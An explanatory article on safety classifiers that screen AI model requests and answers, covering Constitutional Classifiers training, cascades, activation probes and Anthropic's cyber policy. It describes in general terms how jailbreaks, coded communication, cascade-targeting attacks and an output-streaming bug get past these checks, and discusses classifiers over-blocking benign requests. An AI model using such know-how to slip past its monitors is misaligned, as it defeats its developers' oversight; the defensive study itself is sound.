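# Safety classifiers as the only check on what an AI model may output

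## What a safety classifier is and when it is the only check

A safety classifier is a trained model that scores how dangerous a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is. The score determines whether the user receives the answer. Companies that offer large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use classifiers to prevent help with, for instance, chemical weapons or break-ins into computer networks. The guarded model is the model whose answers the classifier screens. In some services, the classifier is the only check that keeps a dangerous answer from the person who asked for it, and there is no rule behind its decisions for anyone to look up.

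The technique grew out of online comment moderation. In 2017 Google's Jigsaw unit opened Perspective, a service that scored comments for toxicity, and in 2022 OpenAI gave developers a free moderation service that scored text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a downloadable language model retrained to label both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. In January 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published Constitutional Classifiers, whose training data come from a written list of permitted and restricted content. Four months later it released Claude Opus 4 under a tier of its safety policy that requires robustness to persistent misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Real-time classifiers are the first measure listed in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*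 (2025). With Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, classifiers became the main difference between a model for the general public and one for a small group of vetted organisations.

### From text to score to decision

Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chat assistant that may discuss the books with readers but must not give away an ending. The publisher collects a few thousand answers, has its editors mark each one as a spoiler or not, and trains a classifier on them. The classifier then scores every draft answer before it goes out. The draft is split into word fragments, which a neural network turns into a long list of numbers. A last step multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. An answer about the author's childhood might score 0.02, a remark that the doctor had more to hide than most might score 0.55, and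 a plain statement of who did it might score 0.98.

Before the software can hold back any of these answers, somebody has to set a threshold, the score above which the classifier acts. The remark about the doctor is held back at a threshold of 0.5 but goes out at 0.7. Unless the publisher has compared scores with counts of actual spoilers, a score only ranks answers from less to more suspicious, and 0.55 does not mean a 55 per cent chance of a spoiler.

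Say the assistant gives 1,000 answers in a week and 20 of them contain a spoiler. The classifier flags 30 answers, of which 18 contain spoilers. The other 12 are harmless, so they are false alarms (false positives). The two spoilers the classifier did not flag are misses (false negatives). Recall, the share of harmful content that the classifier catches, is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. The flag rate, the share of all answers that it flags, is 3 per cent. Readers will complain about the false alarms, but the publisher learns of the misses only if someone goes through the 970 answers that went out.

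Some users will reword a request until they get an answer that the model's safeguards should have stopped. A way of prompting that gets such answers is called a jailbreak. A minor jailbreak works only in narrow circumstances or needs fresh effort for every question, whereas a universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a field. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because they expect an attacker to need many answers. For weapons, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that yields one answer would not help that person much.

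Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in strictness. In the 2025 safeguards report, a jailbreak counts as universal if it yields detailed and accurate information for most questions in a domain. In a footnote to the Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic defines one as any prompt, script or harness (the software that drives a model through a task) that lets a user work with the model as if the safeguards were absent. A team that finds no universal jailbreak under the launch post's definition may still have found one under the looser 2025 definition.

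### Classifiers and explicit rules

The publisher could also have written an explicit rule to hold back any answer in which a character's name and the word "murderer" appear in the same sentence. An explicit rule is a written condition that the system applies as written, so a reader can check which rule decided a case. If an author finds that this one suppresses all talk of chapter two, where the detective wrongly accuses the doctor, the author can point to the rule and ask for a change. But the rule lets through "keep an eye on whoever pours the sherry", and no number of revisions will cover every hint that English allows. A classifier trained on enough hints will catch many that nobody thought to list, but its decisions are harder to explain. If the author asks why the remark about the doctor was held back, the publisher can give only the classifier's score of 0.55, which results from a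 very large number of multiplications, and no single one of them is the reason for the decision.

Working systems use both kinds of check. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes trained classifiers for many types of policy violation, which run alongside a fixed comparison for child sexual abuse material. Software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image and looks for it in databases of known material. Anyone with access to the database can confirm a match, but an image that is in no database produces no match.

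Harmful requests about hacking are too varied for a lookup of this kind, so a classifier's ability to generalise is very useful there. 10a Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for money) out of a guarded model and failed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, the firm found that the classifiers detected not only risky keywords but also the broader operational pattern once enough pieces had appeared together, which a word list cannot do. Twenty hours on one task is a small trial, and the outside firms mostly tested a variant of an older Claude model with very similar safeguards, so the finding is stronger evidence for the method than for the exact product.

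ALICE, another firm in the same round of tests, also could not complete any of the tasks, but it found that the system inconsistently blocked marginal requests with both defensive and offensive uses. A classifier has no clauses, as an explicit rule would, that could explain why it blocked one request and let a similar one through. When Fable 5 blocks a request made through Anthropic's programming interface, the developer gets a category as the stated reason, but the category gives only the field, not the feature of the text that pushed the score over the threshold.

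Constitutional Classifiers are trained on examples generated from the constitution, a written list of what the model should and shouldn't help with. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Outsiders can argue with that sentence as policy, but no software consults it when the system runs. Experiments are the only way to find out whether the classifier learned what the developer wanted.

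### One model, two releases

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. In its launch post of 9 June 2026, Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, at first through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. The two models differ in their safeguards, which a footnote to the post gives as the reason for their separate names.

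The main safeguards among these are new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competitor. The system card adds a fourth area, the development of frontier language models by others. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of being refused, and the app tells the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the rationale is that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. On the programming interface, the system blocks flagged requests by default, and developers who want a fallback have to build one or opt in.

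Anthropic can lift the classifiers for one field and keep them for others. The Glasswing partners got the model without the cyber safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. Everyone else gets the full set, which in June sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the safeguards broad deliberately and conceded that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's testing.

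The design remained in place after both models were suspended in June, following US export controls prompted by a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that the models had returned with a new classifier. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again described two configurations with identical weights, one for general access and one with more permissive safeguards for vetted users.

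### A test for the only check

A classifier is the only check on an answer if nothing else would stop the answer once the classifier passes it. Developers do not usually describe their systems this way. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic called its approach "defense in depth", meaning a set of mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse. The layers in the 2025 safeguards report include training the model to refuse, real-time classifiers, slower and more powerful classifiers that review conversations afterwards, manual vetting of users who want an exemption, a bug bounty (payment for reported jailbreaks), and contractors who monitor forums and black markets.

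The length of such a list is a poor guide to how well any single answer is checked, because the layers act at different times. Later review, bounties and market surveillance take effect after the user has the text. They can shorten the time a jailbreak works, which matters a great deal against an attacker who needs weeks of help, but they cannot take an answer back. Vetting happens earlier, but it only limits who can use Mythos 5 and does not affect what unvetted users ask Fable 5. The fallback to a second model, which has its own refusals and safeguards, helps only when the classifiers flag a request. Requests they pass go straight to the more capable model.

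A second classifier stage is not always a second check either. Fable 5's cyber safeguard is a cascade in which a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious cases to a larger classifier. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The larger classifier does not check traffic that the probe lets through.

For a public model this leaves one real candidate for a second check at the moment of delivery, namely the guarded model's own trained refusals. That suggests a practical test. Switch the classifier off, leave everything else on, send the requests that the classifier should stop, and count the answers that come through. For those answers the classifier is the only check. If the guarded model by itself refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, and the classifier catches a share *c* of the rest, then

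share of harmful requests answered = (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*).

The classifier's recall, *c*, has to be measured on requests that the guarded model answers, because a wording that gets past the model's refusals may also get past the classifier. In that case, recall measured on plain requests would overstate how safe the model and classifier are together.

Mythos 5 without safeguards is Fable 5 with the classifiers off, so its results in the system card show how often the model refuses without them. In one evaluation, Anthropic gave the model 61 malicious programming requests, such as writing malware, and ran each ten times. The model refused in 90.25 per cent of runs. Training is therefore a substantial second check on plainly malicious requests, and the classifier is the only check in roughly one run in ten. Another 61 requests were sensitive but permissible, such as probing a website for vulnerabilities.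 The model helped in 99.64 per cent of those runs, which the evaluation counts as the correct response. But Anthropic designed Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block potentially harmful dual-use work as well, and there the model's own refusals add almost no protection.

Results on long technical tasks are similar. ExploitBench is a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 managed to run arbitrary code on more than half of the 41 flaws in its uninterrupted attempts, so its training evidently did not prevent this. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 turns.

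Outside the fields the classifiers cover, harmless responses are due almost entirely to the model's training. On harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, without the extra instructions that Anthropic's own app adds, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response 97.09 per cent of the time and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, 96.94 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error, so the classifiers added nothing measurable. Whether a classifier is the only check therefore depends on the kind of request, not on the product as a whole.

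Whether the classifier is the only check also depends on who is asking. The figures so far come from undisguised requests. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic stated that many publicly known universal jailbreaks get around the trained refusals of most AI models, and its own measurements support this for the models of that time. In a test of the first Constitutional Classifiers, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without classifiers and 4.4 per cent succeeded with them on. In the formula, *r* is 14 per cent and *c* is about 95 per cent, so the classifier was the only check on 86 of every hundred attempts. Later models may refuse more under attack, but a developer who wants to count trained refusals as a second check should measure them against jailbreaks as well as plain requests.

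Anthropic's 2025 report treats an outage in which its output classifiers fail and the model answers harmful queries instead of returning an error as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period in which a universal jailbreak is available. The other layers on the list do not make up for the loss. The test therefore includes what a service does when its classifier does not respond. No unscreened answer gets out if the service returns an error, but only the guarded model's refusals remain if it answers anyway.

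## Writing the policy and training the classifier on it

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so a developer who wants it to follow a written policy must first turn the policy into many correctly labelled texts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic does this, though it omits some details for security. People write a list of categories, and language models write most of the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that changed much else but kept this way of making training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two publicly downloadable classifiers built on the same idea.

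### From a list to a trained classifier

The entries in the constitution are short descriptions in ordinary English. Two typical entries from the paper are "purifying restricted chemicals", which is restricted, and "explaining high-school chemistry", which is permitted.

The restricted side of the full list for chemical weapons takes up less than a page. It covers obtaining, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on them. The permitted side has more than a hundred entries, including harmless chemistry, everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as setting up a Ponzi scheme. "Permitted" means only that this particular classifier should not flag the subject. Several of the everyday entries, such as the purification of natural gas and release systems for a computer program, share words with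 the restricted side. Because the data includes such examples, the word "purification" alone is a poor guide to the label.

Next, a language model writes requests that fit each category, and then answers to them. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write much of the restricted half, so Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model, which is trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes open-source software for the same job, warns that a model simply told to write "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own training rather than the policy. For the school entry, the helpful-only model might write a pupil's question about why salt dissolves in water and a reply explaining why. For the restricted entry, it writes a request for help with purification, an answer that gives the help, and another that is harmless.

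Helpful-only models still sometimes refuse. If one answered the purification request with "I can't assist with that" and the reply stayed in the data as an example of a dangerous answer, the classifier might learn to flag refusals. A second language model therefore looks for refusals and removes them.

The researchers then use models to create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the originals, adding different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. The changes should preserve the meaning, so each new example keeps the original's label. The pupil's question is still permitted in Portuguese, and the purification request is still restricted inside a short story. Detection generally improved as the team added more kinds of variation. But if Portuguese appears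 mostly in disguised attacks, the classifier can learn to treat Portuguese as a warning sign. To prevent this, *HaloGuard 1.0* includes both permitted and restricted examples in each of its 46 languages.

The training data can also include machine-generated attacks. A helpful-only model takes descriptions of known jailbreak methods and a forbidden request, such as the one about purification, and writes a longer attack around the request. Many of these attacks drew answers that had little to do with the original request, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The team kept only the attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those a helpful-only model gives when asked directly. To balance them, it added about as many harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together generally made up less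 than 2 per cent of the training data. The team left both out when training its later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the harmless questions were so close to the restricted categories that they made the boundary less clear.

Finally, the training data includes pools of harmless text that do not derive from the constitution. Anthropic collected these from outside contractors, not from its customers' conversations. They represent the ordinary requests that nobody would think to list.

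Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, turns all this into a classifier. The 2025 system has one classifier for requests and one for answers. The request classifier receives each request inside a fixed template that ends with the words "The dialog was", and it learns to continue with "harmful" or "not harmful". The answer classifier has an extra final layer that produces a score after every token, the word fragments into which software splits text. Its training minimises

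loss = λ × *L*(text) + the sum of *L*(label, *t*) over every position *t* in the answer.

*L*(label, *t*) is large when the score after *t* tokens disagrees with the label of the whole answer. *L*(text), weighted by λ, is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and it keeps the model close to ordinary language modelling. When an answer about purification has the label "harmful", a low score increases the loss at every position, even in a polite opening sentence, so training favours predicting the label early. Training on the reply about salt pushes the scores down in the same way. After thousands of such corrections, the service runs on the resulting weights and does not use the entry about high-school chemistry in any decision.

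### What the permitted categories add

The permitted list helps a classifier catch jailbreaks, so a developer worried about weapons has reason to keep it even when time is short. Sharma and colleagues tested its effect by training classifiers without the examples generated from the permitted categories, while keeping the contractors' pool of harmless text. Including those examples improved robustness, the share of jailbreak attempts that the classifier caught, by over 40 per cent.

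Examples of harmless text help a classifier catch attacks because they allow a lower threshold. The researchers set the threshold using harmless requests, so that false alarms stay within a limit. Suppose a classifier trained without the permitted examples gives the pupil's question about salt a score of 0.6, because most of its training examples about chemistry were dangerous. To let the question through, the developer has to raise the threshold above 0.6, and a disguised attack that scores 0.55 then gets through as well. If a classifier gives the question 0.1 instead, the developer can set a much lower threshold. The damage from leaving out the permitted categories therefore appeared as missed attacks. If the team had kept one threshold for both classifiers, more of the damage would probably have appeared as false alarms.

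The team also removed the three groups of permitted entries one at a time. Performance fell each time, even when the removed entries covered topics such as Ponzi schemes and sandwiches. The drop was clearest for the answer classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers.

*HaloGuard 1.0* takes the idea further, with a constitution of 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful one, the developers generate a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and the alarming vocabulary but changes the intent. For example, a request to write malware might be paired with a request to explain the same malware to security students. The smaller of the two classifiers, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a better average score on seven benchmarks than open competitors up to 30 times its size. This result reflects the whole method, so the pairs' contribution is unclear, but it suggests that well-chosen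 examples can make up for a good deal of size.

### A published policy with four categories

A list is fairly easy to write for chemical weapons, since few people have a lawful reason to purify the chemicals concerned. In cybersecurity, however, the same work often serves both attack and defence. After Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a four-category description of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block.

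| Category | One item | Intended treatment | Reason for the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block | Attackers gain far more from help than defenders do |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, a trial break-in to find weak points | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors | Lawful and criminal work look alike; they differ in who does them and with what authorisation |
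| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution | Use tends towards defence |
| Benign use | Log analysis | Allow | It improves security, with little or no chance of abuse |

The precaution in the third row, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, is to have the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

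The policy draws finer distinctions than its headings show. Debugging malware is a prohibited use, but taking it apart to see how it works is benign. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, while a scam without malware is outside the scope of these classifiers. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, but it blocks them because the potential harm is high and real attacks often include them.

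Finding vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find the flaw, and as low-risk if they could. The same request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic changed this policy in September 2026 with Fable 5.1, when it began to allow everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. According to the technology site tbreak, the newer model still blocks penetration testing, exploit generation and vulnerability scans of binaries, the compiled form in which most software is sold.

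The four categories publicly describe what the classifiers are for, but the training examples behind them are not public. SC Media, citing the system card, reported that the training data included "violative cyber exchanges" and attacks by "internal automated red-teamers", which resembles the pipeline for the chemical weapons classifiers. Outsiders cannot tell how many examples, if any, covered each item on the list.

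### Where the policy and the classifier part

Some disagreements between the policy and the classifier arise because entries in the policy overlap. The chemical-weapons constitution restricts "data on how to access chemical laboratories" and permits "accessing a college laboratory". A student who asks how to book the college's chemistry laboratory fits both entries. The text does not settle which one applies, so the classifier's decision depends on which examples the helpful-only model happened to write and what the classifier learned from them.

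The list can also have gaps. It has entries for school chemistry, soap, fireworks and batteries, but little at the level of a graduate course. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the classifiers flagged 1.5 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26 per cent of those in GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. The researchers attributed the difference to the classifiers' limited grasp of difficult chemistry. Their finding that larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions, when detection was held equal, supports this explanation. But a larger model may also be better at handling topics the list leaves out, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the classifiers' grasp of chemistry or from gaps in the list.

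Wrong labels are another source of error. The label on a synthetic text comes largely from the instructions the model was given to write it, so a text that strays from those instructions gets the wrong label. The refusals and off-target attacks in the pipeline were errors of this kind, and the team had to build filters for both. Borderline texts may have no agreed label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of downloadable classifiers, found that public datasets and existing classifiers follow inconsistent safety policies. Its classifiers have a third label, "controversial", for requests on which reasonable policies differ. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed the harmful requests that its classifiers appeared to have missed and concluded that most of them were mislabeled in the benchmark. A company reviewing its own product's errors has an interest in this finding, but the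 inconsistency that the Qwen report describes makes it believable.

More and cleaner data would reduce these errors, but it would not help with a category that depends on who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people send an identical request for help to get into a server, and 950 of them have the owner's permission. A classifier that reads only the request gives all 1,000 the same score, so it must either block the 950 who have permission or let through the 50 who don't. No training example can fix this, because the text doesn't show who has permission. Claiming permission in the request adds little, since an attacker can make the same claim. For Fable 5, Anthropic blocks high-risk dual use for everyone, whatever their reasons. The policy's distinction between lawful and criminal testing is therefore applied only when users are vetted for Mythos 5.

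A classifier also doesn't adjust when the facts behind a category change. If a rule refers to what other models can do, the training examples reflect what those models could do when the examples were made. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June may be one that several models can find by autumn, but the classifier will keep treating requests for it the same way until someone retrains it.

Synthetic prompts differ from what people really type. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes freely generated prompts as clean in vocabulary and uniform in style, which makes a classifier look more accurate in testing than it will be in use. Its developers therefore model their prompts on the style of real collections. Real inputs can also be long. In a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate costs, the average input was about 19,300 tokens, or dozens of pages. A classifier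 trained only on single questions would rarely receive similar inputs in use. The team's system-prompt variations and longer attacks help close this gap, and the team recommends including real traffic in the tests.

Retraining a classifier can open a new gap between what the policy allows and what the classifier flags. To return Fable 5 to service, Anthropic trained a new classifier against one technique, which researchers at Amazon had reported. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The policy Anthropic published afterwards lists debugging as benign. Anthropic knew of the side effect and announced it, but a user who had read only the policy would not have expected more flags on debugging requests.

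### How far the constitution explains the classifier

Sharma and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that the classifiers' intended behaviour is "interpretable by examining the constitution categories". As a claim about intended behaviour, this is largely right, since outsiders can read the list and object to an entry. The list also helps the developer correct errors. If the classifier keeps flagging harmless questions about dyes, the developer can look for an entry on dyes, add one if it is missing, generate examples and train again. The team reduced false alarms with a similar process in preliminary experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution of Fable 5's biology classifier, generated new data from it and retrained the classifier.

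The published constitution is incomplete even as a statement of intentions. It omits that the team also trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication with the model. The template around each request includes a rule to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. A novelist who teaches the chatbot an invented language for a fantasy book could have a request blocked and find no explanation in the constitution's list of chemicals. The rule makes sense because an answer in code can hide anything from a classifier that reads only answers. The paper does mention the rule in its account of the training.

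The safety margin creates a similar difficulty for Fable 5. Under its policy, many low-risk requests should go through, but a large fraction will be blocked. Almost any pattern of blocking low-risk requests would be consistent with this, so a user whose scan of a public website is blocked cannot tell from the policy whether the block was a mistake or an intended effect of the margin.

The best evidence in the 2025 paper on how classifiers actually behave comes from an experiment that varied the model used as the starting point for training. The team used the same data and settings to train classifiers from three versions of one model: one with no fine-tuning, one with the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one with further training to be only helpful. The version with no fine-tuning produced the best classifier. The researchers suspect that the earlier training of the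 other two interfered, for example by leading them to treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons. Whatever the cause, the same constitution produced classifiers of different quality, so nobody can tell from the constitution which of them is in service.

*HaloGuard 1.0* makes a stronger claim, that its constitution provides "an auditable basis for model behavior". Its classifiers name a category with each verdict, which looks like a reason for the verdict. Studies of classifiers that read their policy at run time give grounds for caution. In *LPG* (2026), researchers took requests that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and ran the classifier again. The verdict should have changed to "safe", but DynaGuard-8B, a specialised classifier, changed it in only 36 per cent of cases. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested the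 *LPG* researchers' own classifier and found that it reliably pointed to the right clause, but that its verdict barely depended on what the clause said. These classifiers had the policy in their input, whereas a classifier trained from a constitution has seen only examples generated from it, so naming a category is weak evidence that the category decided the verdict.

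## Choosing where the classifier looks and what it costs

A developer can use the same labelled examples to train a classifier that reads the user's request, the guarded model's answer, or both together, or to train a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. The choice affects which harmful exchanges the classifier can catch, how long users wait, and how much computing the developer pays for. Anthropic cut the computing needed for its Constitutional Classifiers by a factor of almost thirty between the first and second generations, mostly by changing what the classifiers read and when.

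### The request, the answer or both

Suppose a reader asks the detective publisher's assistant "Was it the doctor?" and the assistant replies "Yes". Any reader might ask that question, and "Yes" reveals nothing by itself, but the two together are a spoiler. A classifier can recognise it only if it reads both.

An input classifier reads only the request, so it can stop a dangerous exchange before the user receives any of the answer. It need not add any delay, because a small classifier can run in parallel with the guarded model and finish before the answer begins, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). But it has to decide without knowing the answer. If it blocks "Was it the doctor?", it does so even in the many cases where the assistant would have declined to say. It can also miss a request whose purpose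 becomes clear only once the model starts to respond.

Classifiers read much more text in requests than in answers. In the Claude.ai exchanges that Sharma and colleagues sampled, answers averaged only about 607 tokens, and the input made up 97 per cent of the text. To make classifiers cheaper to run, a developer therefore has to reduce the compute used to read requests.

An output classifier reads only the answer, so how the user disguised the request makes no difference if the answer explains in plain words how to purify a restricted chemical. It can miss an answer that makes sense only alongside the request, like the "yes" above. It also adds a small delay, because a separate classifier can score text only after the guarded model has written it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the delay at one or more forward passes (runs of the text through the classifier's network).

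The first Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for inputs and one for outputs. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of red-teaming prompts, 14 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone, 2 per cent with the input classifier added and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers. But further testing revealed exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the response looked dangerous enough to flag.

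Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that produced it. It first scores the request alone. As the answer appears, it scores each new batch of tokens with the request still in its context. The software stores the intermediate results from reading the request, so the classifier does not have to reread it for every batch. The team's existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges, so they did not need a new training method.

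Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as with the older pair. The computation required rose by 50 per cent because a model the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, replaced the even smaller model that had read the answers before.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Chat services usually show an answer as the model writes it. A classifier that waited for the full answer would have the most information, but the user would have nothing to read until the answer was finished. The output classifier of Sharma and colleagues instead predicts after every token, from the text so far, whether the whole answer will be harmful. Once its score passes the threshold, the software stops sending text.

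The service cannot take back words that the user has already read. The system also does not resume an answer after stopping it, so after one high score the user loses the rest of the answer, even if the rest is harmless. The classifier's training should account for this.

The training loss described earlier needs a prediction at every position. Two natural choices are the classifier's current score, *s*ₜ, and the running maximum, *m*ₜ, which is the highest score so far. If a harmless 100-token answer scores 0.8 at the tenth token and 0.1 everywhere else, a service with a threshold of 0.7 would cut it off at the tenth token, and the user would lose nine-tenths of the answer.

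The usual penalty for a score *s* on harmless text is −ln(1 − *s*), which is about 0.1 for a score of 0.1 and 1.6 for a score of 0.8. Added up over the current scores, the penalties come to about 12, compared with 10.5 for an answer with no spike. With the running maximum, every position from the tenth onwards counts as 0.8, and the total is about 147. Training on the running maximum therefore makes the penalty for a single spike reflect its effect in use, where one spike is enough to stop the answer. On a harmful answer, this training is more lenient, because the score only has to rise once and may fall again after the service has stopped.

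The drawback is that the running maximum passes corrections back through only one token, the highest-scoring one, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one definition to the other:

prediction at *t* = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × *m*ₜ

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

A classifier can correctly block an answer but do so too late, after harmful text has already appeared. The researchers checked for this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7 per cent when it scored them whole. They cut off each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the point where the score first passed the threshold, then asked a language model whether the remaining text was already harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17 per cent of all attempts, which leaves about 95.5 per cent stopped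 in time.

The software around the classifier can also deliver text that the classifier has flagged. During Anthropic's paid red-teaming programme, one participant's submission looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The classifier had in fact flagged the content, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 further tokens, roughly a hundred words of English. A test of the scores alone would have missed the error, because the scores were right. Testers can find it by comparing the position of the flag with the last token that reached the user. Cunningham and colleagues also found during later work that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the service from end to end.

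### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive classifier

Most requests are nowhere near a weapon, so paying a good classifier to read all of them is wasteful. A cascade avoids most of that expense. Its cost per exchange is

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both stages were exchange classifiers. The first was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77 per cent of that. Improving the second stage further would therefore save little compute, so the remaining savings had to come from a first stage that used less.

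Many false alarms are acceptable in a first stage, because a flag leads only to a second reading, not a refusal. The team set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. Misses are more serious, because nothing corrects them. If the first stage sends 98 of every 100 harmful exchanges to the second, and the second catches 95 per cent of those, the cascade catches about 93 of the 100.

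Against an attacker, the weaker stage may matter even more than this multiplication suggests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that someone who finds a reliable way past the first stage never faces the second. On a fixed set of test prompts, some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strong classifier alone. They attribute this to the two classifiers making different mistakes, so the first stage cleared harmless requests that the second would have flagged. They caution that this advantage might not hold against people who target the first stage.

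### Reading the guarded model's activations

The cheapest first stage uses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the software normally discards after use. A linear probe turns these numbers into a score with the same calculation as the last step of a text classifier:

score at *t* = σ(*W* · ψₜ + *b*)

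Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The sum inside the brackets is called the logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and negative logits give lower scores.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving in computation with a model that has 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A probe on all layers has about 188,000 weights and needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many. The probe also adds almost no delay, since its score can be ready at the same time as the model's next token.

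Probes have practical limits that text classifiers don't. Only a company that runs the guarded model can read its activations, so a firm that uses the model through an API ordinarily can't add its own probe. Activations also differ between models, so each new model needs a new probe. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, which is a reason not to let it block anything by itself.

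Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The first was smoothing, which averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training so that a single odd token would not get a whole answer flagged. The probe performed worse without averaging and with much longer averages. In use, the system instead keeps a moving average that gives the newest logit a fixed weight and the old average the rest, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

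The other change is a softmax-weighted loss, which gives some positions in an answer more weight than others:

loss = the sum of *w*ₜ × *L*(label, *t*), with *w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all positions

*L*(label, *t*) is again the penalty for a score that disagrees with the label, *z*ₜ is the smoothed logit at position *t*, and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high logits. The researchers set τ to 1.

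Two of the publisher's answers might open with the same paragraph about the doctor's childhood, but only one goes on to name the murderer. An unweighted loss pushes the paragraph's scores up in the answer that names the murderer and down in the other, so they settle near 0.5, although the paragraph is harmless in both. With the weights, a position with a logit of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a logit of −4. The probe can then score the opening paragraph low in both answers with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the murderer's name high. If the probe confidently flags a position in a harmless answer, that position receives nearly all the weight, so the penalty is large.

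This serves the same purpose as the running maximum, but corrections reach more than one token. In the team's comparison, it performed better than both the running maximum and the gradual mixture that Sharma and colleagues had used. Probes on every layer also missed fewer attacks than probes on only some layers.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

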